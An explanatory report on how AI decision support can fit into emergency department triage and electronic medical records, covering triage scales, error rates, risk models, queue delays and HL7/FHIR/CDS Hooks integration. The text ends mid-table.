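# Fitting AI decision support into emergency department triage and electronic medical records

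## What happens between arrival and treatment, and where can software advise?

Emergency departments take patients without appointments, and when more arrive than the beds and staff can handle, some must wait. Staff therefore see patients in order of urgency rather than arrival. Triage is a brief assessment on arrival, usually by a nurse, of how urgently a patient must be seen. It results in an acuity level, which most hospitals rate from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nurses and doctors record that level, and nearly everything they do afterwards, in the electronic medical record (EMR), the hospital's software for patient data, notes and orders.

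Decision support software can draw on the same record to give staff patient-specific advice or risk estimates while they decide, but the decision remains theirs. Many of the newer tools use machine learning, meaning statistical models fitted to the records of past visits. A tool's usefulness depends heavily on when it gives its advice, because the decision, the person making it and the contents of the record all change several times during a visit.

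### One patient's path

Suppose a 67-year-old woman walks in on a busy afternoon with a vague discomfort in her chest. Before anyone makes a clinical decision, a clerk takes her name, date of birth and reason for coming, and opens a visit in the EMR. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes this step at the University Hospital Bonn, where it happens before triage and gives each patient a unique case number. If she has used the hospital before, the record already holds her old diagnoses, medicines and admissions.

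The triage nurse makes the first decision. The nurse looks at the patient, asks about her discomfort, measures her vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation) and assigns a level. The nurse has little time for this. Among the 145 heart and lung patients in *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* (2024), triage took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five. The nurse then types a short note with the main complaint, relevant history, vital signs and level. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language software for emergency care, describes this note as the basis for later decisions. There are no blood results or scans yet. The patient has older records, but triage nurses often lack the time to search them, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the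 Emergency Department*, a project page of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Patients with chest pain usually get one early test, an electrocardiogram (ECG), which many departments let the triage nurse start under a standing protocol.

While the patient waits, her name appears on the tracking board, a live screen that shows every patient's location, acuity level, time since arrival and outstanding tests. The charge nurse, who runs the floor, uses it to decide who gets the next free bed. Her acuity level affects how soon she is seen, what kind of room she gets and whether a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant treats her. Patients with minor problems may go to a fast track, a separate area for quick treatment and discharge. If she gets worse in the waiting room, a nurse can raise her level and should note why. Once a physician or advanced practitioner has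 seen her, the level is not updated, so late in a visit it is a poor guide to how ill she is.

In the treatment room, a physician takes over the decisions, examines the patient and orders tests, probably including one for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Results reach the EMR over the following hours. The physician's note records the patient's account, the findings, a provisional diagnosis and a plan. The last step is the disposition, which is the decision to send her home, admit her to a ward or intensive care, or transfer her elsewhere.

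If the wards are full when she is admitted, she stays in the emergency department, which hospitals call boarding, and continues to use a room and nursing time that new arrivals need. Boarding contributes to crowding, which occurs when demand exceeds the department's beds and staff. Crowding is dangerous. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) cites a cohort study in which patients admitted during overcrowded periods had a 34% higher risk of dying within ten days.

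Crowding also affects triage decisions. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) warns that colleagues press triage nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full, and that nurses have tended to assign levels by bed availability instead of the patient's condition. A model trained on nurses' recorded levels will probably reproduce some of that tendency along with their clinical judgment.

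### How the scales grade urgency

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) scale, with estimates ranging from over 70% to 94%. The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order.

At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. If so, the patient is level 1. At point B, the nurse looks for patients who could deteriorate and assigns level 2 for a high-risk situation, new confusion or lethargy, or severe pain or distress. If both answers are no, the nurse moves to point C and estimates how many types of resource the patient will need before someone can decide on disposition. Two blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and a chest radiograph as two, and tablets or crutches as none. At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs of everyone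 not assigned to level 1 or 2. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the patient's level.

The table gives the handbook's criteria and examples. Its last column comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020.

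| ESI level | Criterion | Example | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs immediate lifesaving intervention | Unresponsive patient | 0.6% |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Fever during chemotherapy | 17.5% |
| 3 | Stable, two or more resources | Young adult with lower right abdominal pain | 61.4% |
| 4 | Stable, one resource | Sore throat that needs a culture | 19.7% |
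| 5 | Stable, no resources | Lost inhaler, no symptoms | 0.8% |

The triage level of the woman with chest discomfort depends almost entirely on point B. Active chest pain that suggests an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle) belongs at level 2. But her discomfort is vague, and the Emergency Nurses Association reminds nurses that cardiac patients may have nausea, fatigue or weakness instead of the classic pain, and asks for particular care with women. If the nurse doesn't suspect a heart problem, the blood tests and radiograph she will need put her at level 3, in the same queue as three-fifths of all patients. Point D may not correct the error, since a beta blocker taken for blood pressure can keep her heart rate normal while she is seriously ill. The handbook cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at point B. An ECG within ten minutes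 can help, because an abnormal tracing moves her to level 2.

Unlike the ESI, the Manchester Triage System sets maximum waiting times. British clinicians developed it in the 1990s, and it is now common across Europe. The nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts to match the complaint, such as "chest pain", and checks the patient for its "discriminators", signs such as cardiac pain or low oxygen saturation that indicate a given urgency. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (2025) calls the method reductive: a patient can drop to a lower category only after the nurse has ruled out the high-priority signs. The result is a colour, and *Which low urgent triaged febrile children are suitable for a fast track?* (2024) lists the maximum wait for a doctor for each: none for red, 10 minutes for orange, 60 for yellow, 120 for green and 240 for blue.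 Nurses may override the flowchart if they document a reason.

In Bonn in 2023, 47% of patients were triaged green and 29% yellow, whereas the Californian patients were concentrated at level 3. The hospitals differ, but so do the scales, since the ESI's lower levels are based on expected resource use and the Manchester colours set a tolerable wait. A vendor therefore can't adapt a tool built around one scale to the other just by renaming the levels.

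### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than their condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Measuring either requires a judgment of the right level, and there is no agreed standard for making it.

Sax and colleagues used EMR data on patients' care to judge whether nurses had assigned the right triage level. Five physicians and three nurses wrote rules for the care expected at each level. For example, a level-3 patient who received a critical drug was undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two resources was overtriaged. Nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9% under these rules. The triage scale identified 66% of critically ill patients. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

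The overtriage figure is somewhat doubtful because it rests on hindsight and on a resource count that omits simple procedures, which the EMR did not reliably record. A patient who needed only stitches, correctly graded level 4, could therefore count as overtriaged. When the team counted only the larger errors, such as a level-2 or level-3 patient going home without using any resources, overtriage fell to about 7% of visits and undertriage to about 1%.

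Rates differ across populations and definitions. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) reports 57.1% overtriage and 8.5% undertriage in behavioural-health visits. *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026) found no agreement in the literature on how common either error is under that system. Missed critical cases are easier to measure. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 ESI studies covering 510,777 patients, defined critical illness as early death or intensive care admission, and found that triage missed about one in five critically ill patients. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,238 patients in Rome who died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses using a regional scale had assigned 9.8% of them non-urgent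 codes.

*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) compared undertriaged with correctly triaged patients for three emergencies, adjusting for age, vital signs and other differences. In aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, undertriaged patients waited 46 minutes for a scan order, compared with 37 for correctly triaged patients, and 48 minutes for a beta blocker order, compared with 31. They also spent 64 minutes longer in the department. The extra hour matters because earlier studies put mortality in dissections close to the heart at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after onset. In subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of brain bleed, undertriaged patients' scan orders came only 2.4 minutes later, which may make no clinical difference, but their orders for blood pressure drugs came 33 minutes later.

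For the third condition, a heart attack visible on the ECG, undertriage made almost no difference to the timing of tests. All 21 departments had a nurse-driven protocol for a rapid ECG, which was typically ordered within five minutes whatever the triage level. The study also used a strict definition of undertriage here. It counted a patient who reached the catheterization laboratory within an hour as undertriaged unless the nurse chose level 1, although the ESI handbook does not treat catheterization of a stable patient as a lifesaving intervention. The protocol may help the woman with chest discomfort more than her acuity level does, provided that someone recognises her complaint as a reason to start it. A better acuity estimate would probably help patients more if their condition has no such protocol.

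An overtriaged patient, one graded as more urgent than they are, takes a monitored bed or a doctor's next free quarter of an hour, and patients with more urgent needs wait longer. A tool that reduces undertriage by moving everyone up a level therefore does not improve triage. Some overtriage is justified for safety, and the Manchester system is designed to allow it, since any high-risk sign moves the patient up. Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge undertriage and overtriage together, because the acceptable balance depends on local staffing, capacity and patients.

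### Four kinds of tool

The tools differ first in when they advise.

At the triage desk, an acuity tool uses the complaint, the vital signs and perhaps the patient's history to suggest an acuity level or estimate the risk of critical illness before the nurse assigns the level. It has the least information of the four tools, and the nurse has a few minutes at most to use it.

Deterioration alerts come later and can repeat. They use new vital signs and laboratory results to warn a nurse or physician that a patient in the waiting room or in a bed is getting worse. Clinicians did this on paper long before machine learning, using early warning scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs. For the woman in the example, an alert could catch a falling blood pressure an hour after triage.

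Software gives diagnosis or treatment advice mainly to the physician, once there is something to interpret, such as an ECG, a troponin result or a scan. It might suggest a cause for the discomfort or a next test.

Admission forecasts estimate whether a patient will need a ward bed. They can start at triage and improve as results come in. Their main users are the charge nurse and the hospital's bed managers, who can look for a bed before the physician has formally decided to admit the patient. This can shorten boarding, but only if the hospital has a bed available. The forecasts do not help with diagnosis.

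One product may do several of these jobs. The Kaiser Permanente project that AHRQ describes set out to predict critical illness, hospital admission and suitability for the fast track from within the EMR. Of the 46 papers on language-processing software that Srirag and colleagues reviewed, 35 dealt with diagnosis and assessment, six with disposition and five with triage, and none reported use in a working emergency department.

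### From recorded data to a probability

Most of these tools contain a risk model. Developers take past visits whose outcome they know, say whether the patient entered intensive care within 24 hours, and turn each into a row of numbers: age, heart rate, a 1 or 0 for chest pain, and so on. In the simplest common form, logistic regression, the computer finds a weight for each item so that the weighted sum *z* best separates the visits with the outcome from those without. It then converts the sum into a probability:

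*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of −3 gives about 5%. For a new patient, the software fills in the same items and applies the same weights. More complex models replace the weighted sum with many decision trees or a neural network, but they can also output a number between 0 and 1. Someone must still choose the threshold at which that number triggers an alert or a higher acuity level.

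Developers usually report a model's quality as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Chance alone gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which outcome it refers to. In Bonn in 2023, Manchester levels assigned by the same nurses to the same patients had an AUROC of 0.83 for intensive care admission and 0.72 for hospital admission in general.

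AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted probability leaves AUROC unchanged, even though the estimates become badly wrong. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether a stated 10% risk comes true in one patient out of ten, and it does not show how many alerts will be false. In the Rome data, where 1.17% of patients died or entered intensive care within a day, the nurses' triage codes reached an AUROC of 0.872, level with the best of five early warning scores. Treating the two most urgent codes as a warning would have caught 90% of those patients. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, would have been 3.3%, or about thirty patients flagged for each one who had the outcome. Restricting the warning to the top code raises that share to 16.7% but catches only 60% of the patients who had the outcome. Bonadia and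 colleagues report one AUROC for both choices, although the workload for staff would be very different under each.

A high accuracy figure can also come from flawed test data. Srirag and colleagues found that tests of triage models typically use notes or records that include information gathered later in the visit, which inflates apparent accuracy. If the woman's test record already mentions her troponin result, for example, it contains information that a triage nurse would not have.

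## How does a new tool slow or disturb triage?

An acuity tool has to fit into an assessment that lasts a few minutes. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* gives average triage times of 1.4, 2.6, about 4 and 5.9 minutes from four studies. Any extra box to tick, value to type or score to read adds to that time while the next patients wait to be seen, so even a tool whose advice is always right can make a department less safe.

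### The routes of disruption

Most simply, a new tool can slow triage by adding a few seconds per patient. Migdal, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Time Cost of Standardized Nursing Screens in the Emergency Department*, timed triage nurses at a hospital in the US state of Georgia as they asked five routine questions about vaccinations, allergies and travel. None of the answers affects the acuity level. Each question took 4.4 to 6.3 seconds on average, or about 25 seconds for all five, and the team estimated that the questions take up 591 hours of nursing time a year. That estimate is somewhat high because it assumes that nurses ask every patient all five questions. In the 200 assessments the team observed, nurses asked about travel only 36.5% of the time, and at the observed rates the five questions take an average of about 18 seconds per patient. These timings suggest that a tool that needs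 one more answer from the patient will probably add about five seconds.

If the tool and the EMR do not exchange data, triage takes longer because the nurse has to type the complaint and vital signs into both. For the woman with chest discomfort, that means entering at least six items twice. The nurse may also mistype a number when reentering it, which could make the tool's estimate less accurate.

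A separate login or window adds delay because the nurse must open another program, perhaps sign in, and find the patient again. Ontario introduced eCTAS, software that recommends a level on the five-level Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale based on the complaint, vital signs and other findings the nurse selects. According to McLeod's (2020) doctoral thesis on the program, each hospital could use the separate provincial web application or build the same advice into its own triage screens.

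An alert that appears halfway through an assessment adds to the interruptions already common at triage. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and found that 57% were interrupted, most often by other nurses. In two-thirds of interruptions, the triage nurse stopped the assessment to deal with the interrupter. Interruptions took up 17% of the triage time in the affected interviews, which would be about 40 seconds of a four-minute triage.

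A tool can also draw the nurse's attention from the patient to the screen. Part of triage is looking at the patient, and a nurse may notice that someone is grey, sweating or short of breath before any measurements are recorded. Evidence that tools interfere with this is mostly opinion. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used an AI triage system. Some worried that a clumsy program with a complicated page would add to the pressure at triage.

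Finally, a tool may move work to someone else. If it raises more patients to level 2, the charge nurse has to find more beds quickly, and somebody has to recheck the flagged patients in the waiting room. Timing only the work at the triage desk will miss these tasks, and will show a false saving if a clerk now enters the history that the nurse used to type. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, warned in an interview that developers sometimes hand nurses tools built without their input, which may add to their burden without solving their problem (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). Goettl wants any redesign of triage to involve a working triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises in software.

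### What half a minute does to a queue

A delay of five or thirty seconds is trivial for the patient at the desk, but its effect on the patients waiting behind depends on how busy the nurse already is.

Suppose one nurse does all the triage, patients arrive at random at an average of 10 an hour, and each triage takes 4 minutes on average. The nurse is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, which seems to leave plenty of slack. But patients do not arrive neatly every six minutes. They come in bunches, and each bunch has to wait while the nurse works through it. The standard model of a queue with a single server, known as M/M/1, gives the average wait before triage begins:

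*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* = *λ* × *s*

Here *s* is the average triage time, *λ* is the arrival rate and *ρ* is the share of time the nurse is busy. With *s* at 4 minutes and *λ* at one-sixth of a patient per minute, *ρ* is two-thirds and the average wait is *sρ*/(1 − *ρ*) = 4 × 2 = 8 minutes. If a tool adds 30 seconds to each triage, the nurse is busy three-quarters of the time and the average wait rises to 13.5 minutes. Adding a full minute makes triage 25% longer but more than triples the wait, to 25 minutes, because the nurse's spare time for clearing bunches of arrivals falls from a third of the hour to a sixth.

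The last column of the table gives the same model for two nurses who share one queue and receive twice as many patients.

| Average triage time | Share of time each nurse is busy | Average wait, one nurse, 10 arrivals an hour | Average wait, two nurses, 20 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 67% | 8 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 4.5 minutes | 75% | 13.5 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 25 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

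Smaller delays also lengthen the wait. With one nurse and a 4-minute triage, a ten-second login raises the average wait from 8 minutes to about 9.5, and 25 seconds of extra questions instead would raise it to about 12.3. Moving the five questions timed by Migdal and colleagues to later in the visit would free about 18 seconds per triage, so a hospital could add a tool that takes that long without lengthening the triage queue, although someone would still have to ask about allergies.

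The model assumes that patients arrive at random but at a constant average rate, and that triage times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that one nurse takes patients in order of arrival, that nobody leaves before triage, and that the queue has been running long enough for the averages to settle.

Real departments violate all of these assumptions. Triage times usually vary less than in the model. At the Ontario hospitals that still used paper before eCTAS, the middle half of triages took between 201 and 341 seconds. If every triage took the same time, the waits would halve to 4, 6.75 and 12.5 minutes, so waits in a real department probably fall between the two sets of figures. Waits rise by the same proportion in both sets. Large departments have several triage nurses, which shortens waits but does not prevent the steep rise,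 as the table shows. Nurses can also hurry when they see a long line.

Extra time per patient does more harm during a surge. A nurse who needs 4 minutes per patient can handle 15 an hour, and one who needs 5 minutes can handle 12. If 13 patients an hour arrive on a busy afternoon, only the second nurse falls behind, and the backlog grows until the surge ends.

Many departments protect their sickest patients from this queue with a quick look on arrival. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* describes a rapid assessment of 30 to 60 seconds, with the aim of triaging every child within ten minutes of arrival. In the two-stage version that McLeod describes, a nurse first decides who can safely wait and sends the others straight to a second nurse for full triage. A slow tool in the second stage then mainly delays patients already judged able to wait. That judgment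 can be wrong. A woman with vague discomfort and a normal heart rate might well be judged able to wait, and if the wait for full triage averages 13.5 minutes, she will probably not be asked about her chest in time to meet the ten-minute target for an ECG.

For many other patients, a longer wait for triage may not lengthen their total wait. If the department is short of doctors or beds, they would have spent those minutes in the waiting room anyway.

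### Tools timed at the triage desk

The best measurements come from the eCTAS program. Research assistants timed 3,808 triages at seven Ontario emergency departments before the departments adopted the tool and 3,489 afterwards. The overall median rose from 312 to 347 seconds. It rose from 256 to 330 seconds at the four departments that had used paper, but fell from 414 to 384 at the three that already recorded triage electronically.

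Typing most likely took the extra time, and the advice itself added little or none. That explanation rests on only three departments, one of which showed no change. The paper departments also remained faster with the tool than the electronic ones, so local routines clearly matter. McLeod waited at least three months after each introduction before timing anyone, so the figures leave out the period when nurses were still learning. The assistants worked only on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the nurses knew they were being timed.

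Accuracy improved over the same period. An experienced trainer listened to 1,491 triage interviews and independently assigned a level to each patient. Against these levels, undertriage fell from 12.6% to 2.2% and overtriage from 12.0% to 5.1%. These rates measure agreement with one expert on the same guidelines that the tool applies, so they do not show that patients fared better. But if the true improvement is even half as large, many departments would accept an extra minute for it, provided that they have the staff to keep the queue short.

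*Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission, left without being seen* (McLeod, 2021) covered 354,176 adult visits to 31 Ontario emergency departments and compared six months with the eCTAS triage tool with the same six months a year earlier. The share of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 2.8% to 3.0%, while the time from triage to a doctor's first assessment hardly changed. Because that time is measured from triage, it would not reflect a longer queue before triage. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the tool, so something else may have caused the small rise in departures.

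Other evidence suggests that new tools can save time. *Electronic and manual registration of Manchester System* reports that nurses triaged faster with electronic Manchester flowcharts than on paper, where triage took slightly over the recommended three minutes on average. With paper, nurses had to consult a manual or rely on memory, while the software put the same information a few clicks away. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites a Chinese emergency department where an AI triage system cut average triage time by 23%, but it gives no details of how this was measured. The Shanghai nurses also expected faster decisions, and one told Mao and colleagues that the system matches the patient to the criteria and quickly suggests a triage level.

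Many claims that AI reduces triage workload are not based on timing data. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reviewed eight studies and listed workload reduction among the benefits. The results it reports under that heading are mostly AUROC and specificity figures, which do not measure how long a nurse spends with the tool.

### When the whole record system changes

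A new EMR changes almost every task in the department at once, so its effects are probably close to the worst that a single tool could cause. *Understanding the impacts of health information systems on patient flow management*, a systematic review, covers four emergency department studies that counted patients who left without being seen. The share rose in three and fell in one. The largest rise, from 24.3% to 42.0%, followed the introduction of computerized order entry. That figure is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. Nearly a quarter of patients were already leaving that department, so it was presumably overloaded, and a small slowdown can have a large effect in an overloaded department.

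Much of the disruption seems temporary. In one study in the same review, a new EMR lengthened stays and made patients less satisfied, but satisfaction returned to its earlier level after eight weeks. *Electronic medical record implementation in the emergency department in a low-resource country* follows a Lebanese hospital that moved from mixed paper and electronic charts to a full EMR. Average length of stay and the time from arrival to an admission decision took about six months to return to baseline. Patient satisfaction did not change significantly. A hospital that judges a tool by its first two months may therefore mainly be measuring how long staff take to learn it.

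The review found only one study that looked at deaths. It compared mortality 28 days after hospital admission before and after a new EMR, and found no change.

### Time at the screen

Physicians have to fit any new tool into a working day in which they already spend more time at the computer than with patients. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) followed 20 emergency physicians at a Los Angeles hospital through one shift each in 2019. The median physician spent 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients. EMR logs showed a further 1.3 hours of computer work after the shift. Including that work, physicians spent about 30 minutes at the computer for each scheduled hour.

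Audit logs, which automatically record every user's actions in the EMR, let researchers study far more visits than an observer could watch. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) used them to analyse 35,187 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. The senior physician spent a median of 6.8 minutes in the record per patient, including 3.7 on documentation and about one on reading the patient's earlier records. A prediction that takes 30 seconds to open and interpret would therefore take about half as long as the physician now spends reading those earlier records. Physicians spent 2.8 minutes longer in the record for the most urgent patients than for the least urgent, after adjustment for other factors, and a handover between physicians added two minutes.

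These figures are too low, partly because the logs do not link tracking-board work to individual patients. Iscoe and colleagues estimate from their earlier research that this work adds about three minutes per visit. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, a commentary on the study, notes that a senior physician may only have to sign a junior colleague's note, which also lowers the average.

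Log studies also differ in how they count a pause. Henreid and colleagues treated a gap of a minute between actions as time away from the record, while *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, an analysis of staff across a large US health system, allowed gaps of up to five minutes. To measure whether a tool adds screen time, a hospital has to use the same cut-off before and after introducing it.

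Emergency department clinicians also switch tasks constantly, which total minutes don't capture. According to *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records*, they changed tasks 1.4 times a minute, compared with 0.9 in ambulatory clinics. No physician in the Los Angeles study went more than 20 minutes without returning to the computer.

### Do interruptions harm patients?

Interruptions change how emergency staff work. pslhub's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* summarises a study in which Westbrook and colleagues followed emergency doctors at a 400-bed teaching hospital. The doctors were interrupted 6.6 times an hour. They appeared to cut interrupted tasks short, and they delayed or never resumed a significant portion of them. An interrupted triage nurse could likewise cut an interview short and leave out a question.

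There is much less evidence of harm. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, only one of which measured task errors directly. In that study, emergency physicians in Sydney who prescribed on paper charts made clinical errors, such as choosing an unsuitable drug, 2.8 times as often when someone interrupted their prescribing. There were only 27 clinical errors, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.5. When the physicians did two things at once, they made 1.9 times as many procedural errors, such as leaving out a unit. Pharmacists rated 94% of all the errors as minor or insignificant. These results are a good reason not to interrupt a prescriber, but the study measured prescribing errors rather than injuries, and prescribing is a different task from triage.

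*Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* also links more interruptions to more errors and near errors, although the nurses corrected 68% of the errors themselves.

Experiments have been less alarming. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three that found no effect on physicians' diagnoses. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians listened to a medical student present a patient and had to stop to check ECGs for a heart attack. Switching tasks made no measurable difference to how accurately they read the ECGs. But the ECGs were the interruption, and the reported result does not cover how well the physicians remembered the student's patient. Forgetting the interrupted task is the greater worry at triage, because the nurse has to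 return to a half-finished interview.

Klanjšek and colleagues conclude that research has not shown that distraction causes patient harm. They also caution against trying to remove every interruption, because some carry information that staff need. Johnson and colleagues found that some interruptions at the triage desk delayed care but others sped it up, such as when a colleague came in to record an ECG. A message about an abnormal ECG should reach the nurse even in the middle of an interview, but a reminder to record vaccinations can wait.

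## How does the tool get its data from the medical record and return its advice?

If the tool can read the complaint and vital signs from the EMR, the nurse does not have to type them twice. Someone still has to choose which event in the record starts the model, which data it receives, how long the nurse waits for an answer and what the screen shows when something is missing. Most of the published rules for this come from Health Level Seven International (HL7), which sets formats for exchanging health data.

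### From registration to stored advice

When the clerk opens a visit for the woman with chest discomfort, the EMR can notify the hospital's other systems. In HL7 version 2, an older message format still common in hospitals, it usually does this with a message called A04. HL7's *Patient Administration* defines an A04 as signaling the arrival of a patient who has no assigned bed, and gives the start of an emergency visit as an example. The message has room for allergies, diagnoses and observations, but at this point the clerk has little to enter beyond the woman's identity. The EMR sends later changes in an A08 message, and it sends an A06 when an outpatient becomes an inpatient, which is a natural point for an admission forecast to stop.

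The nurse then enters the complaint and the vital signs, though software can do part of this work. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, describe a triage system at nine Shanghai hospitals that automatically takes vital signs from the hospital's information system and uses language processing to interpret the complaint.

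Some event must start the model. At registration, the software has the woman's age, sex and past diagnoses but not her blood pressure. When the nurse files the finished assessment, the software has all the measurements, but the nurse has already chosen a level. The best time to run the model is after the last important measurement and before the nurse chooses a level, but in a four-minute triage that gap may be well under a minute.

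The model also needs the patient's history. Past diagnoses do not depend on today's vital signs, so the software can collect them at registration and hold them until the nurse saves the measurements. It then has to transfer only the new values while the nurse waits.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments adopted. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical illness, emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical illness or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears in the nurse's normal workflow within seconds, and the nurse may choose a different level.

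In the last step, the hospital should store the advice, the time it appeared, the version of the model, the values the model used and the triage level the nurse chose. If the record holds only the advice, nobody can tell later whether a poor recommendation came from a bad model or from a missing blood pressure reading.

### Six ways to connect

Technically, the simplest arrangement is a model inside the EMR vendor's own system. It reads the same database as the triage form and can show its answer on that form. But the hospital depends on the vendor for the choice of models and changes to them.

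The EMR can send the tool a version 2 message whenever an event occurs. Many hospitals already have these message feeds, so they are an easy source of data on arrivals and updates. For the nurse to see the tool's advice, the tool also has to send a message back, and the EMR needs a field on the triage screen to show it.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's newer standard. It divides the record into standard units called resources, such as a patient, a visit or an observation, which other software can request over a web connection. For example, a tool can request one patient's latest haemoglobin result without receiving the whole chart. FHIR defines the form of the data and the requests, but not when a triage tool should run or where its advice should appear.

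SMART on FHIR adds a way to open an outside app from the EMR. HL7's *SMART App Launch* (2023) explains that the EMR can pass the current patient and visit to the app, so the nurse does not have to search for the patient again. The app opens in a new browser window or in a frame within the EMR (*EHR launch sequence*). A busy nurse may not open the app if it requires a click. *SMART App Launch* also covers background services that read the record with no user present. A deterioration tool could use such a service to recalculate the risk of everyone in the waiting room every few minutes.

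Under HL7's *CDS Hooks* specification, the EMR starts the exchange by calling an outside service when a user reaches a set point in the work, known as a hook. The EMR sends the name of the hook and the identity of the user and patient, usually with some FHIR data. The service returns one or more "cards". Each card has a summary of under 140 characters and an urgency grade (info, warning or critical), and it may offer suggestions the user can accept or a link to a SMART app. The EMR controls whether and how cards appear, so a tool that works well in one hospital's EMR may look quite different in another's.

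A separate web dashboard needs the least cooperation from the EMR vendor. It can run on version 2 messages or FHIR data, but staff have to leave the triage form to look at it.

| Connection | What starts the model | Where the advice appears | Main difficulty at triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inside the EMR | Any event the vendor supports | Triage form or tracking board | Depends on one vendor |
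| HL7 version 2 messages | Arrival or update message | Wherever the hospital builds a field | No ready-made route back to the nurse |
| FHIR requests alone | The tool's own schedule | Not defined | Needs a separate trigger and display |
| SMART on FHIR app | A user opens the app | Window or frame | Extra click |
| CDS Hooks | A defined step in the user's work | Card in the EMR | No standard hook for triage |
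| Web dashboard | Messages or a schedule | Separate screen | Staff must look away from the form |

Hospitals can combine these methods. An A04 message could start retrieving the patient's history through FHIR, and a hook could start the model once the vital signs are in. For an acuity tool, the best choices are probably a model inside the EMR or a CDS Hooks service, because both can put the advice on the triage form without a click. A dashboard makes more sense for bed managers, who watch many patients at once and do not have to respond within a minute.

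CDS Hooks lets a service propose "system actions", which the EMR may apply without asking anyone. A hospital that wants nurses to decide the acuity level should not accept system actions that set it. HL7 also limits the service to data that the current user may see. This protects privacy, but if a hospital hides psychiatric notes from triage nurses, for example, the same patient could receive a different estimate when a physician opens the chart.

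The tool's record of how staff respond is also incomplete. The EMR can report that a user accepted a suggestion or overrode a card, with a reason if the user gave one, but it sends nothing when the user ignores the card. Suppose a tool issues 100 cards, and nurses accept 20, override 10 and ignore 70. The tool's log would show that nurses accepted 67% of the time (20 of the 30 responses), although they took the advice on only 20% of the cards. The hospital therefore needs a log of every card displayed. HL7's *Change Log* lists feedback as new in version 2.0 of the standard, so an EMR that supports only version 1.0 has no standard way to report any response.

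### Which CDS Hooks moment suits triage?

HL7 keeps the standard hooks in a separate library and grades the maturity of each from 0 (a draft) to 6 (ready to finalise). The table uses the plain descriptions in *Types of CDS Hooks* by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The maturity grades come from HL7's *CDS Hooks Library* for the two hooks now up for a vote at the top level, and from HL7's *September 2023 Hook Maturity Ballot* (2023) for the others.

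| Hook | When the EMR calls the service | Maturity | Possible use in an emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
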